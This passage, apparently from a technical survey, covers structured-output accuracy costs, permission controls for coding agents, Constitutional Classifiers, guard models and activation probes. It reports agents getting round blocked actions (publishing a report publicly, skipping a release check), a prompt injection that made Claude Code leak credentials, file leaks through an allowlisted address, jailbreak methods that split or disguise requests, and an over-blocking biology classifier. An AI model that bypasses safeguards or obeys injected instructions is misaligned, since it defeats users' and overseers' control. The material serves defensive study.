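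*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) connects the distortion to wrong answers. The distortion at each step is log(1/α), where α is the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens, and the distortions add up along the text. If the model was going to write a brace anyway and α is 0.9, the distortion is about 0.1. If the model was about to write "The answer is" and the brace had a probability of 0.02, the distortion is 3.9. After a run of forced brackets, quotation marks and field names, the model has to write its answer as the continuation of a text that it would almost never have produced.

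In their example, a model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply in a single JSON field. Under masking it answers 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. If it first writes an unrestricted draft and then fills in the field while it can still see the draft, it correctly answers 14. Over six models and four sets of reasoning problems, drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%. The draft makes the brackets more probable, but it also lets the model work through the algebra, so reduced distortion probably accounts for only part of the gain.

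### Valid format and wrong answers

Enforcing a format can hide errors that would otherwise be visible. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three very small models on simple problems in areas such as arithmetic and logic. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs fitted the schema and 19.7% contained the right answer. Enforcing the schema raised the share of outputs that fitted it to 100% but lowered the share with the right answer to 11.0%.

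Enforcing valid JSON barely changed the share of outputs usable by a program that needs both a valid format and a right answer, which went from 12.0% to 11.0%. Many of the right answers produced without enforcement were in broken JSON, so they did not count toward that share. But the share of outputs that were valid and wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The scaffold can try again when broken JSON causes an error, but valid JSON with a wrong value passes through without one.

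In a second test by Ray, a small model had to turn meeting requests into calendar entries, and all its outputs were valid JSON with or without enforcement. The share of correct entries was 91.5% without enforcement and 48.0% with it. Nearly all the failures had the wrong duration. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the model produced a valid entry for 180 minutes.

Losses are not always this large, and researchers disagree about their cause. Verma used 200 school maths problems to compare free text, JSON requested in the prompt, and JSON enforced by a mask. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

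| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

In Verma's tests, asking for JSON lowered scores only slightly or even raised them, whereas enforcing it lowered Llama's score by 25 points. Verma describes the enforced result for gpt-oss as noisier. *The Format Tax* (2026) instead reports losses in every open model tested and attributes them to the request, with enforcement adding little. Verma tested only three models on one kind of problem, which is too little evidence to overturn that finding, but a 25-point loss in a widely used model is too large to dismiss. Prompts, schemas and software versions differ between such experiments, so a developer has to run the three conditions on her own system.

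She also has to check the length limit. In Verma's first run, Qwen scored 27.2% in free text, far below its usual score, because the program cut off its long working before it reached the answer. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that JSON can use up the space instead. With an elaborate JSON format in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% on hard competition maths, largely because its answers ran out of room. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%, and its loss remained when Fan raised the limit fourfold.

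Stronger models lose less accuracy when they must answer in JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% on the same problems with or without it. On harder problems from the AIME competition, Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, although that is only seven problems out of 133. Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, so accuracy falls when the task is already close to the model's limit. This fits the results but is hard to test independently, because the main sign that a model is near its limit is that it starts to fail.

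Researchers agree more about the remedy than about the cause. Fan had Haiku reason in plain text and then put the result into JSON, which raised its score from 54.3% to 82.0% in a separate run where free text alone scored 89.0%. *The Format Tax* also recommends separating reasoning from formatting. Adding a reasoning field to the schema seems to be a weaker fix, because Fan's format already had one. Leaving no room for reasoning is the worst option. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply only with a tool call, it mostly skipped the reasoning and solved 10% of the problems, compared with 60% in free text. Developers can also train a model on the grammar it will have to follow, which raised the quality of masked outputs by an average of 9.8 points in *GrammarRL* (2026).

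The guarantee of valid output can fail for large schemas. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured-output modes from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from long documents. The share of valid results fell from 51% with ordinary prompts to 37% with these modes. Each company's system supports only part of the JSON Schema standard and rejects schemas that use unsupported features. No model produced a valid result for a 369-field schema for company filings, with or without the structured-output mode.

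A model can fit a schema almost every time and still fill in many wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on filling in schemas from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4 fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were right, and the best model on values reached 80.4%. The scoring is strict, and counts "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American". But some errors add information that isn't in the source, such as "American country music artist" where the source has only "country music artist".

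The same gap between valid and correct output appears when the output is an action. Verma tested models on choosing a software tool and filling in its arguments. Enforcing the format raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, and enforcement left their accuracy at about 55%. Verma also included requests for which no tool was suitable, and Mistral-7B called one anyway in 54% of these cases. Someone therefore still has to decide whether a well-formed command should run.

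### One deletion under five controls

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder, and the agent issues a command to delete a subfolder called "old_results" that holds the only copy of a year's measurements. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) names unintended deletion as a risk of giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, access to a user's files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, describes a similar case adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the code, and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on his own machine.

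The simplest control is to withhold permission to delete. If the agent tries to delete the measurements, the operating system returns an error and the files remain. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can open a folder as read-only, as read-write, or with permission to write but not delete, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. If the no-delete mode lets the agent change existing files, the agent could still overwrite the measurements. Read-only access prevents both deletion and overwriting, but it also prevents the agent from tidying anything.

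An allowlist names the commands that can run automatically, and the scaffold blocks all others or refers them to a person. Claude Code's built-in list contains tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, so the deletion would not run automatically. The danger is broad entries that users add for convenience. Permission to run any Python program, for example, includes permission to run one that deletes the folder. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had added a rule of their own for shell commands. It gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for rules that allow a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

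A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files and network connections a program can reach. If an agent deletes a project's measurements while working on a temporary copy, the originals are safe. But if the sandbox lets the agent write to the real folder, the measurements are lost, because the sandbox is designed to protect only what is outside that folder. Anthropic's documentation on *sandbox environments* warns that an agent can still modify a project it can write to and, if it has network access, leak any data it can read.

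The scaffold can also make the deletion reversible by moving files to a holding area or saving a snapshot first. Programmers already have version control, which stores earlier states of a project, and this is why Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a separate check. But version control can restore only what someone has saved in it, so it can't restore the measurements if nobody added them. If a deletion is reversible, nobody needs to judge it beforehand, but somebody has to notice the loss while the backup still exists. Backups don't help with an email or a published file, because the agent can't undo other people having read it.

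Finally, the scaffold can show the command to the user and wait for approval. Of the five controls, only this one can draw on the user's knowledge that no other copy exists. It helps only if she reads the request and recognizes from the folder's name what it contains. If she has already approved forty harmless commands that afternoon, she may well approve this one without checking.

### How often users click "yes"

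Users approve nearly all of these requests. The approval rate is 93% in Anthropic's two engineering articles on Claude Code and 97% in the company's August 2026 announcement. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If only 2 requests in 100 are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 98%. The rejected plans are weak evidence that users are careful, because people reject plans for many reasons besides danger. To find out whether users catch dangerous commands, someone has to plant such commands among the requests they review.

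Anthropic tested how often people reject dangerous approval requests, using 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were taking part in a study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

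Real users may do better than 13.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the owner of the measurements would. Anthropic also had a reason to publish an unflattering figure for human review, since it was announcing an automatic replacement. But the decline over a session is what we would expect if people had stopped reading, and longer sessions with an agent involve more requests.

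Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for problems, which may suit skilled programmers but requires them to notice problems in time.

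One response is to ask users for approval less often. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that allows writing only inside the project and blocks network access by default, the number of requests fell by 84%. The remaining requests concern actions that cross a boundary, so they are more worth reading. Most users of Cowork can't interpret shell commands, so they gain little from being asked to approve them. For that product, Anthropic went further and ran the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system.

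Anthropic's other response is to use a classifier to decide what to block. It blocked 89% of the planted commands and became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. A classifier lacks the certainty of a fixed rule, but it can take some context into account. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Harm that the rules permit

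A model that is blocked from using a word can still express its meaning in other words. If a hospital used masking to keep "HIV" out of its letters, a model could still write "the virus that causes AIDS". A schema for those letters might require a date in one field and one of twelve department names in another, but if it also has a free-text field for notes, the model could put another patient's diagnosis there. Restricting every field to a short list of options would prevent this, but it would also make the letters useless for most purposes. Masks therefore work best for outputs that are naturally narrow, such as a choice among five departments, though the model can still choose the wrong one.

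Rules that list permitted actions have the same weakness. Anthropic reports that outsiders showed Cowork could leak a user's files through a network address on its own allowlist. The address was on the list because Cowork needed it to function. Anthropic had thought of the list as a set of safe destinations, but concluded that each entry grants access to everything an agent can do at that destination. It now also checks whose account the traffic belongs to.

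Agents also look for ways around a blocked path, without hostile intent. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, a safety check stopped a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. If a rule blocks one route to a harmful result, the agent may try another, so a developer has to decide which effects to prevent and then find all the routes to them. This is harder with more capable models, because they find routes that nobody thought to list.

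Rules that limit access work regardless of who gave the instructions, which is an advantage over checks that try to judge intentions. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with hidden instructions to send out secret login details, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Human approval offers little protection when the user has supplied the instructions, and a classifier that compares actions with the user's request finds no mismatch. A sandbox can still prevent the leak by keeping the login details out of reach or blocking the outgoing connection.

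That protection depends on the sandbox being set up correctly. Developers, including Anthropic in August, reported that misconfigured test environments let AI agents reach real systems in 2026. In its own products, Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up well and that the weak point was a component it had written itself to filter network traffic. Strong isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Companies that installed Cowork found that their security software could not inspect activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic has so far responded by letting administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, which is too late to stop an action in progress.

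## Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

A classifier, often a small language model, scores the text as a whole, so it can catch forbidden content whose wording gets past a rule that matches specific words. If the score exceeds a threshold, the scaffold can block the text or send it for a closer check.

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of one such system, Constitutional Classifiers, which is meant to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Training already teaches Claude to refuse such requests, but users can get around this with jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first generation of the system, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the second. Nearly all the authors worked at Anthropic,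 so most of the figures are the company's own measurements of its product.

### From a written policy to a score

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and few real conversations show someone extracting weapons instructions. Sharma and colleagues therefore generated examples from a written policy, which they call a constitution:

1. They wrote two lists of categories in plain language. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the harmless list includes common medications and high-school chemistry. The harmless list is there to keep the classifier from rejecting everything that mentions chemistry.
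2. A language model without safety training wrote questions across these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. Further models translated and paraphrased the examples and wrapped them in known jailbreak techniques. One model also invented new attacks.
4. The team added harmless conversations, which it collected from contractors and not from Claude's users.
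5. They trained language models on the labelled texts to return a score for harmfulness.

If the policy changes, the developer can edit the lists, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. Anthropic did this in the summer of 2026 for Claude Fable 5, which had launched with a classifier that blocked almost all questions about biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, updated the training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, blocks on biology questions fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests and on research with both harmless and harmful uses, but it doesn't publish a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change let more harmful requests through.

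A classifier trained this way also inherits the gaps in its policy. If the policy omits a type of harm, the synthetic examples will include it only by accident.

### Stopping an answer partway

The first generation used two classifiers. One read the prompt, and the other scored the answer after every token as the model wrote it. Suppose a 400-token answer turns dangerous at token 150. The generation loop would not stop there on its own, but the scaffold can use the scores to halt it soon after, so the model never writes the rest.

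Training such a classifier is awkward because the labels apply to whole conversations. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph, but only one later becomes harmful. If training counts every token equally, the paragraph carries the label "harmful" in half of the examples, and the classifier learns to give it a score of 0.5.

False alarms are also a problem, because the classifier can raise one at every token and a single alarm ends the answer. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of harmless 500-token answers would be cut off. Real scores aren't independent, but an isolated spike can still cut off a harmless answer.

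Cunningham and colleagues addressed both problems when they trained a probe for the second generation. If z_t is the probe's raw score at token t, they first average it over the last 16 tokens:

m_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

They then weight the training error at each token by

w_t = exp(m_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(m_s / τ)

where the constant τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If the averaged score is −4 in the harmless opening and 2 in the harmful part, each token in the harmful part counts e⁶, or about 400, times as much. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless at almost no cost. In an answer that is harmless throughout, the same weighting penalises any stretch with a high score, which is what the developer wants, since that stretch would have cut the answer off.

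Halting an answer doesn't undo what the user has already read, and it works only if the surrounding software stops the output when the classifier flags it. During a test of the first generation, one participant seemed to have broken the system completely. Sharma and colleagues traced this to a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

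Other developers build classifiers that work during generation. *PGuard* (2026) scores answers every ten tokens in its tests, which include a streaming version of Qwen3Guard, an open classifier from Alibaba. Scoring less often uses less compute but may let a few more harmful tokens through.

### Choosing the threshold

The rarer bad outputs are, the larger the share of a classifier's flags that are false alarms. Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is bad, and the classifier has a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A million outputs then contain 100 bad ones and 999,900 good ones. The classifier flags 95 of the bad ones and about 1,000 of the good ones, so only 95 of 1,095 flagged outputs, or 8.7%, are bad. In general, if b is the share of bad outputs, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flagged outputs that are bad is

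b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The table uses invented figures to show how one classifier's misses and false alarms change across three thresholds, again with 100 bad outputs in a million.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Bad outputs missed | Good outputs flagged | Share of flagged outputs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 1% | 1 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Middle | 5% | 0.1% | 5 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
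| High | 20% | 0.01% | 20 | 100 | 44.4% |

The right threshold depends on how much harm a miss would do and on what happens to flagged outputs. At the low threshold, nearly 10,000 people per million would be denied a harmless answer. This may be acceptable if the one remaining miss could help someone build a weapon, but not if it is a rude joke. False alarms do less harm if flagged outputs go to a second classifier, because they then mostly just use extra computing time.

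This trade-off can be large. Sharma and colleagues tuned their first prototype to catch attacks, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. For the improved version, they set limits on false alarms in advance, such as an increase of at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

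The improved system blocked 95% of attack prompts that used techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the model's own training alone. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to computing costs. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so the average over all users understates the increase a chemist would see.

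A threshold also gives the intended false alarm rate only on traffic similar to the prompts used to set it. To aim for a 5% rate, a developer scores a set of harmless prompts and puts the threshold where 5% of them score higher. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, did this with 200 curated instructions and then applied the threshold to prompts from real users. For one detector, the false alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it protected. The detectors read a model's internal signals, and the protected models were small and several years old, but any classifier can miss its target rate when users' prompts are messier than the ones used to set its threshold.

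They also criticise AUROC, a popular summary score that averages a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, including ones that would produce far too many false alarms to be usable. A detector can score well on AUROC and still miss most attacks of a particular type at the threshold a developer would choose.

Anthropic deliberately accepted many false alarms with Fable 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. The company made this margin wider than in any earlier launch. When the classifier blocks a request, the scaffold sends it to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch.

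The margin is also meant to keep small failures from leading to seriously harmful behaviour. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method did not get past the margin, because it reached only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that the later Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its classifiers still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

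### Judging an answer together with its question

If a user asks which of two illnesses a named patient has, the answer "Yes, the second one" discloses a diagnosis. A classifier that screens only answers will pass it, because it discloses nothing without the question. A classifier that screens only questions can't determine whether the model will answer or decline.

Attackers exploited this gap in the first generation of Constitutional Classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces that the model puts back together. In the other, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer so that it means little without the prompt. These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack but only to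 49% under another, so a better-designed attack might preserve more of the model's ability.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then uses it as context to score the answer while the model writes it. To compare it with the first generation, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack both systems and counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got useful answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions. The outsiders found 13 in 695,000 queries against the first-generation system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. That is less than half as many per query, but at the first system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced only about 4, so chance could explain the difference.

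The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, because a larger model now had to read the answers as well as the prompts.

### A cheap screen before a costly classifier

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running the best classifier on all of them wastes money. In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier, which makes the decision. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this handoff to escalating a request to a manager instead of declining it.

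In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the screen used about a third as much compute as the second classifier and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If screening an exchange takes 1 unit of compute and the second check takes 3, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units per exchange, compared with 3 for running the second classifier on everything. The screen accounts for 77% of the 1.3 units, matching the share they report. With savings from newer models and better engineering included, this cascade used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier.

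The saving comes with extra misses, because the second classifier never reads what the screen lets through. If the screen misses 2% of bad outputs and the second classifier misses 5% of those that reach it, the cascade misses

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069, or 6.9%

The cascade blocks a good output only if both classifiers flag it, so it never blocks more good outputs than the second classifier would alone. A developer can therefore set a low threshold for the screen, which reduces its misses but escalates more outputs to the second classifier. In the cost example, escalating 20% of traffic instead of 10% would raise the average cost from 1.3 to 1.6.

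Cunningham and colleagues set their screen to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests. Outside testers then found high-risk vulnerabilities at almost the same rate as with the exchange classifier alone. The second classifier was also a newer model, so the similar rates don't show that the screen let no additional attacks through.

The final version replaces the screen with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations of the model it protects. Claude already computes those activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. On recorded attacks, a probe that read every layer nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged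 more harmless science questions.

This probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. The two tend to make different errors, so the system combines their scores for the final decision, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

### What the January 2026 tests measured

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. They report compute relative to their own implementation of the first generation, and vulnerability rate as the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries.

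| System | Compute | Vulnerability rate | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in added computation. Anthropic reports that the final system adds roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. The evidence on robustness is weaker. The last figure in the vulnerability column is based on one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the first generation's rate. The three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in total, compared with about 19 expected at that rate. They are probably more robust than the first generation, but these results don't establish which of the three is strongest. Anthropic also changed the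 rewards and some of the questions between tests.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the system scored in the background. It is much lower than the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but only about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table, and slightly higher than the rates of the two systems before it. It also counts everything the system flagged, harmful or not. If 1 query in 10,000 were harmful, the system would flag 500 of every million queries, and at most 100 of those could be harmful, so at least 80% of the refusals would be mistakes.

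Cunningham and colleagues also report that, in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, no one found a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that got passing answers to all eight test questions. The questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and participants could earn up to $35,000 for such a strategy. A language model graded each answer against a list of details taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. The one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, must have produced passing answers to six or seven questions.

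So the claim could hold even if a strategy extracted detailed answers to most of the questions, and the test covered no other kinds of harm. Earlier claims of this type also did not last. In the 2025 test, none of the 183 active participants broke the prototype on all ten questions, but Anthropic later reported one universal jailbreak from a bounty programme, and attackers in the newer tests found four against the first-generation system. For the two-stage cascade, no participant's strategy matched the detail of an unguarded model on every question, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using substantial effort and automated tools.

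The grading could make the danger look larger or smaller than it was. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants in 2025 had often exploited the grader, by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that gained points through their length. Those successes probably overstate the danger. But participants could collect a reward once their answers reached half the full detail, so they had less reason to find out whether a strategy could extract more.

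### Open classifiers on unfamiliar languages and tasks

Most developers can't build a system like Anthropic's, so they use an open classifier, often called a guard model. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), a university-led comparison, tested eight guard models and seven general-purpose models in English and ten African languages. The test is based on questions that 155 experts from six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders, had written to provoke bad answers. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should handle each question. Other models then wrote conversations in which the assistant either followed or broke the rules, and each tested model had to tell which.

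The table gives F1 scores for some of the models. F1 combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. In the middle column, the rules are in English and the conversations are in an African language. In the last column, both are in the African language.

| Model | All English | Conversation translated | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
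| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 671B (general-purpose) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Nearly every model lost accuracy outside English, and models that scored well in English did not reliably score well in other languages. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 26 points lower than the smaller one when both texts were in an African language. NeMoGuard became almost useless, while PolyGuard's accuracy remained steady but mediocre.

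The gap between models in English exists partly because the test measured how well they follow a developer's own rules. gpt-oss-safeguard can take those rules as part of its input, whereas the first four guards in the table apply fixed categories of harm. Poor translation might explain some of the losses in other languages, which this difference doesn't explain. Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate, and native speakers checked only small samples in four of the languages.

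General-purpose models matched or outperformed most of the specialised guards. The best of them in the fully translated test, DeepSeek-3.1, has 671 billion parameters, so running it on every exchange would be expensive. It would make more sense as the second stage of a cascade, but the cheaper first-stage classifier would still have to work in Swahili or Yoruba.

Guard models also do badly when they judge what an agent did instead of what a chatbot wrote. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) tests them on records of agents' actions. Llama Guard 3 missed 60% of the unsafe records in one set and 90% in another. A large general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-397B, missed 12.5% and 21%. *BraveGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing guard, reports that a Qwen3 guard missed 84% of unsafe cases on another test of this kind. An ordinary Llama model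 missed under 2% there, but its overall accuracy was 55% because it labelled too many harmless cases unsafe.

Even in English chat, results on public tests may not carry over to new attacks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on published prompts and on 145 newly written ones. The model with the best overall accuracy fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that some published prompts were in the guards' training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many presented harmful requests as business or research tasks, but real attackers use such disguises too.

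Young also found that two of the guards sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. Guards of this type are language models and can produce bad automatic outputs too. A scaffold should therefore accept only a recognised verdict from a guard and treat any other reply as a failed check.

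## Using internal signals that the model does not act on

A model's activations sometimes carry traces of an error that a classifier reading only the text would miss, as in the concept-injection experiments. An external check can read these traces and respond. It can also respond to things the model states but doesn't act on, such as low confidence. However, these signals rarely show how to correct the problem.

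### How a linear probe works

A linear probe, like the one in Constitutional Classifiers, takes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and turns it into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, each layer has 3,584 activations per token, so a probe on one layer has 3,584 weights and one constant. The developer either uses the activations at the last token of the prompt or averages the activations over all the prompt's tokens.

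To train a probe, a developer records activations on labelled examples and adjusts w and b until the bad examples score high and the good ones low. The labels determine what the probe learns to detect. A probe trained on the label "this message describes a medical emergency" learns to detect such messages, not to predict whether the model will overlook the emergency. The probe also picks up any other difference between the two groups of examples, such as length or writing style.

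Researchers usually report a probe's performance as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one. Suppose three bad cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two good cases score 0.5 and 0.1. The bad case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a bad and a good case, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average.

### A probe for medical hazards

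Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave 400 patient messages to Qwen 2.5 7B and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Doctors had judged 256 of the messages harmless and 144 hazardous, for reasons such as drug interactions and overdoses. A program searched the model's answers for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor". By this count, the model caught 65 hazards (45.1%) and raised false alarms on 40 harmless messages (15.6%). A probe trained on the doctors' judgements reached an AUROC of 98.2% at its best layer.

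Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions, but this compares two different measures. They subtract 45.1%, the share of hazards the model caught at one particular false alarm rate, from 98.2%, the share of pairs the probe ordered correctly. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. Of the 400 messages, the probe classified 385 correctly, or 96.25%, while the model's own answers were right for 281, or 70%. Even if all 15 of the probe's errors were missed hazards, it caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%.

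Some of the remaining difference comes from the keyword search, which missed answers such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better search, the measured share of hazards the model caught rose to 72.9%.

The choice of messages may also have raised the probe's AUROC. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. A rule that called every doctor-written message hazardous would be right 80% of the time and have an AUROC of about 0.83 without using any medical content. The probe did better than that, so it probably detected more than who wrote the message. But its AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer, where the network has done very little processing, so much of the signal may come from the choice of words. The probe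 might do much worse in a hospital, where all the messages are real.

### Steering the model towards the right answer

If the activations contain the right answer, changing them might make the model give it. Basu and colleagues tried four methods. One used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, so that a researcher can set any concept by hand. The other three used Qwen:

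- **Feature steering** uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations down into features. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features associated with hazards and held the top 20 at the levels typical of hazards that the model had caught.
- **Activation patching** adds a direction to the activations at layer 22, much as concept injection does. The direction runs from the average missed hazard to the average caught one.
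- **Separator-vector steering** adds the equivalent direction at layer 23.

The table shows how many missed hazards each method corrected and how many caught hazards it lost.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to high but realistic levels | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
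| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: feature steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing hazard concepts in Steerling worked no better than changing random ones. Feature steering had no effect, possibly because later layers compensated for the change. The separator vector did best, but it only raised the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80, while the probe by itself caught at least 129. These counts exclude harmless messages, so they don't show whether the steered model raised more false alarms. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as an independent monitor that sends doubtful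 cases to a person.

One possible reason steering did so little is that the activations that mark a message as dangerous overlap only partly with those that accompany a warning. In their measurements, the direction that separates hazardous from harmless messages is about 60 degrees from the direction that separates caught from missed hazards.

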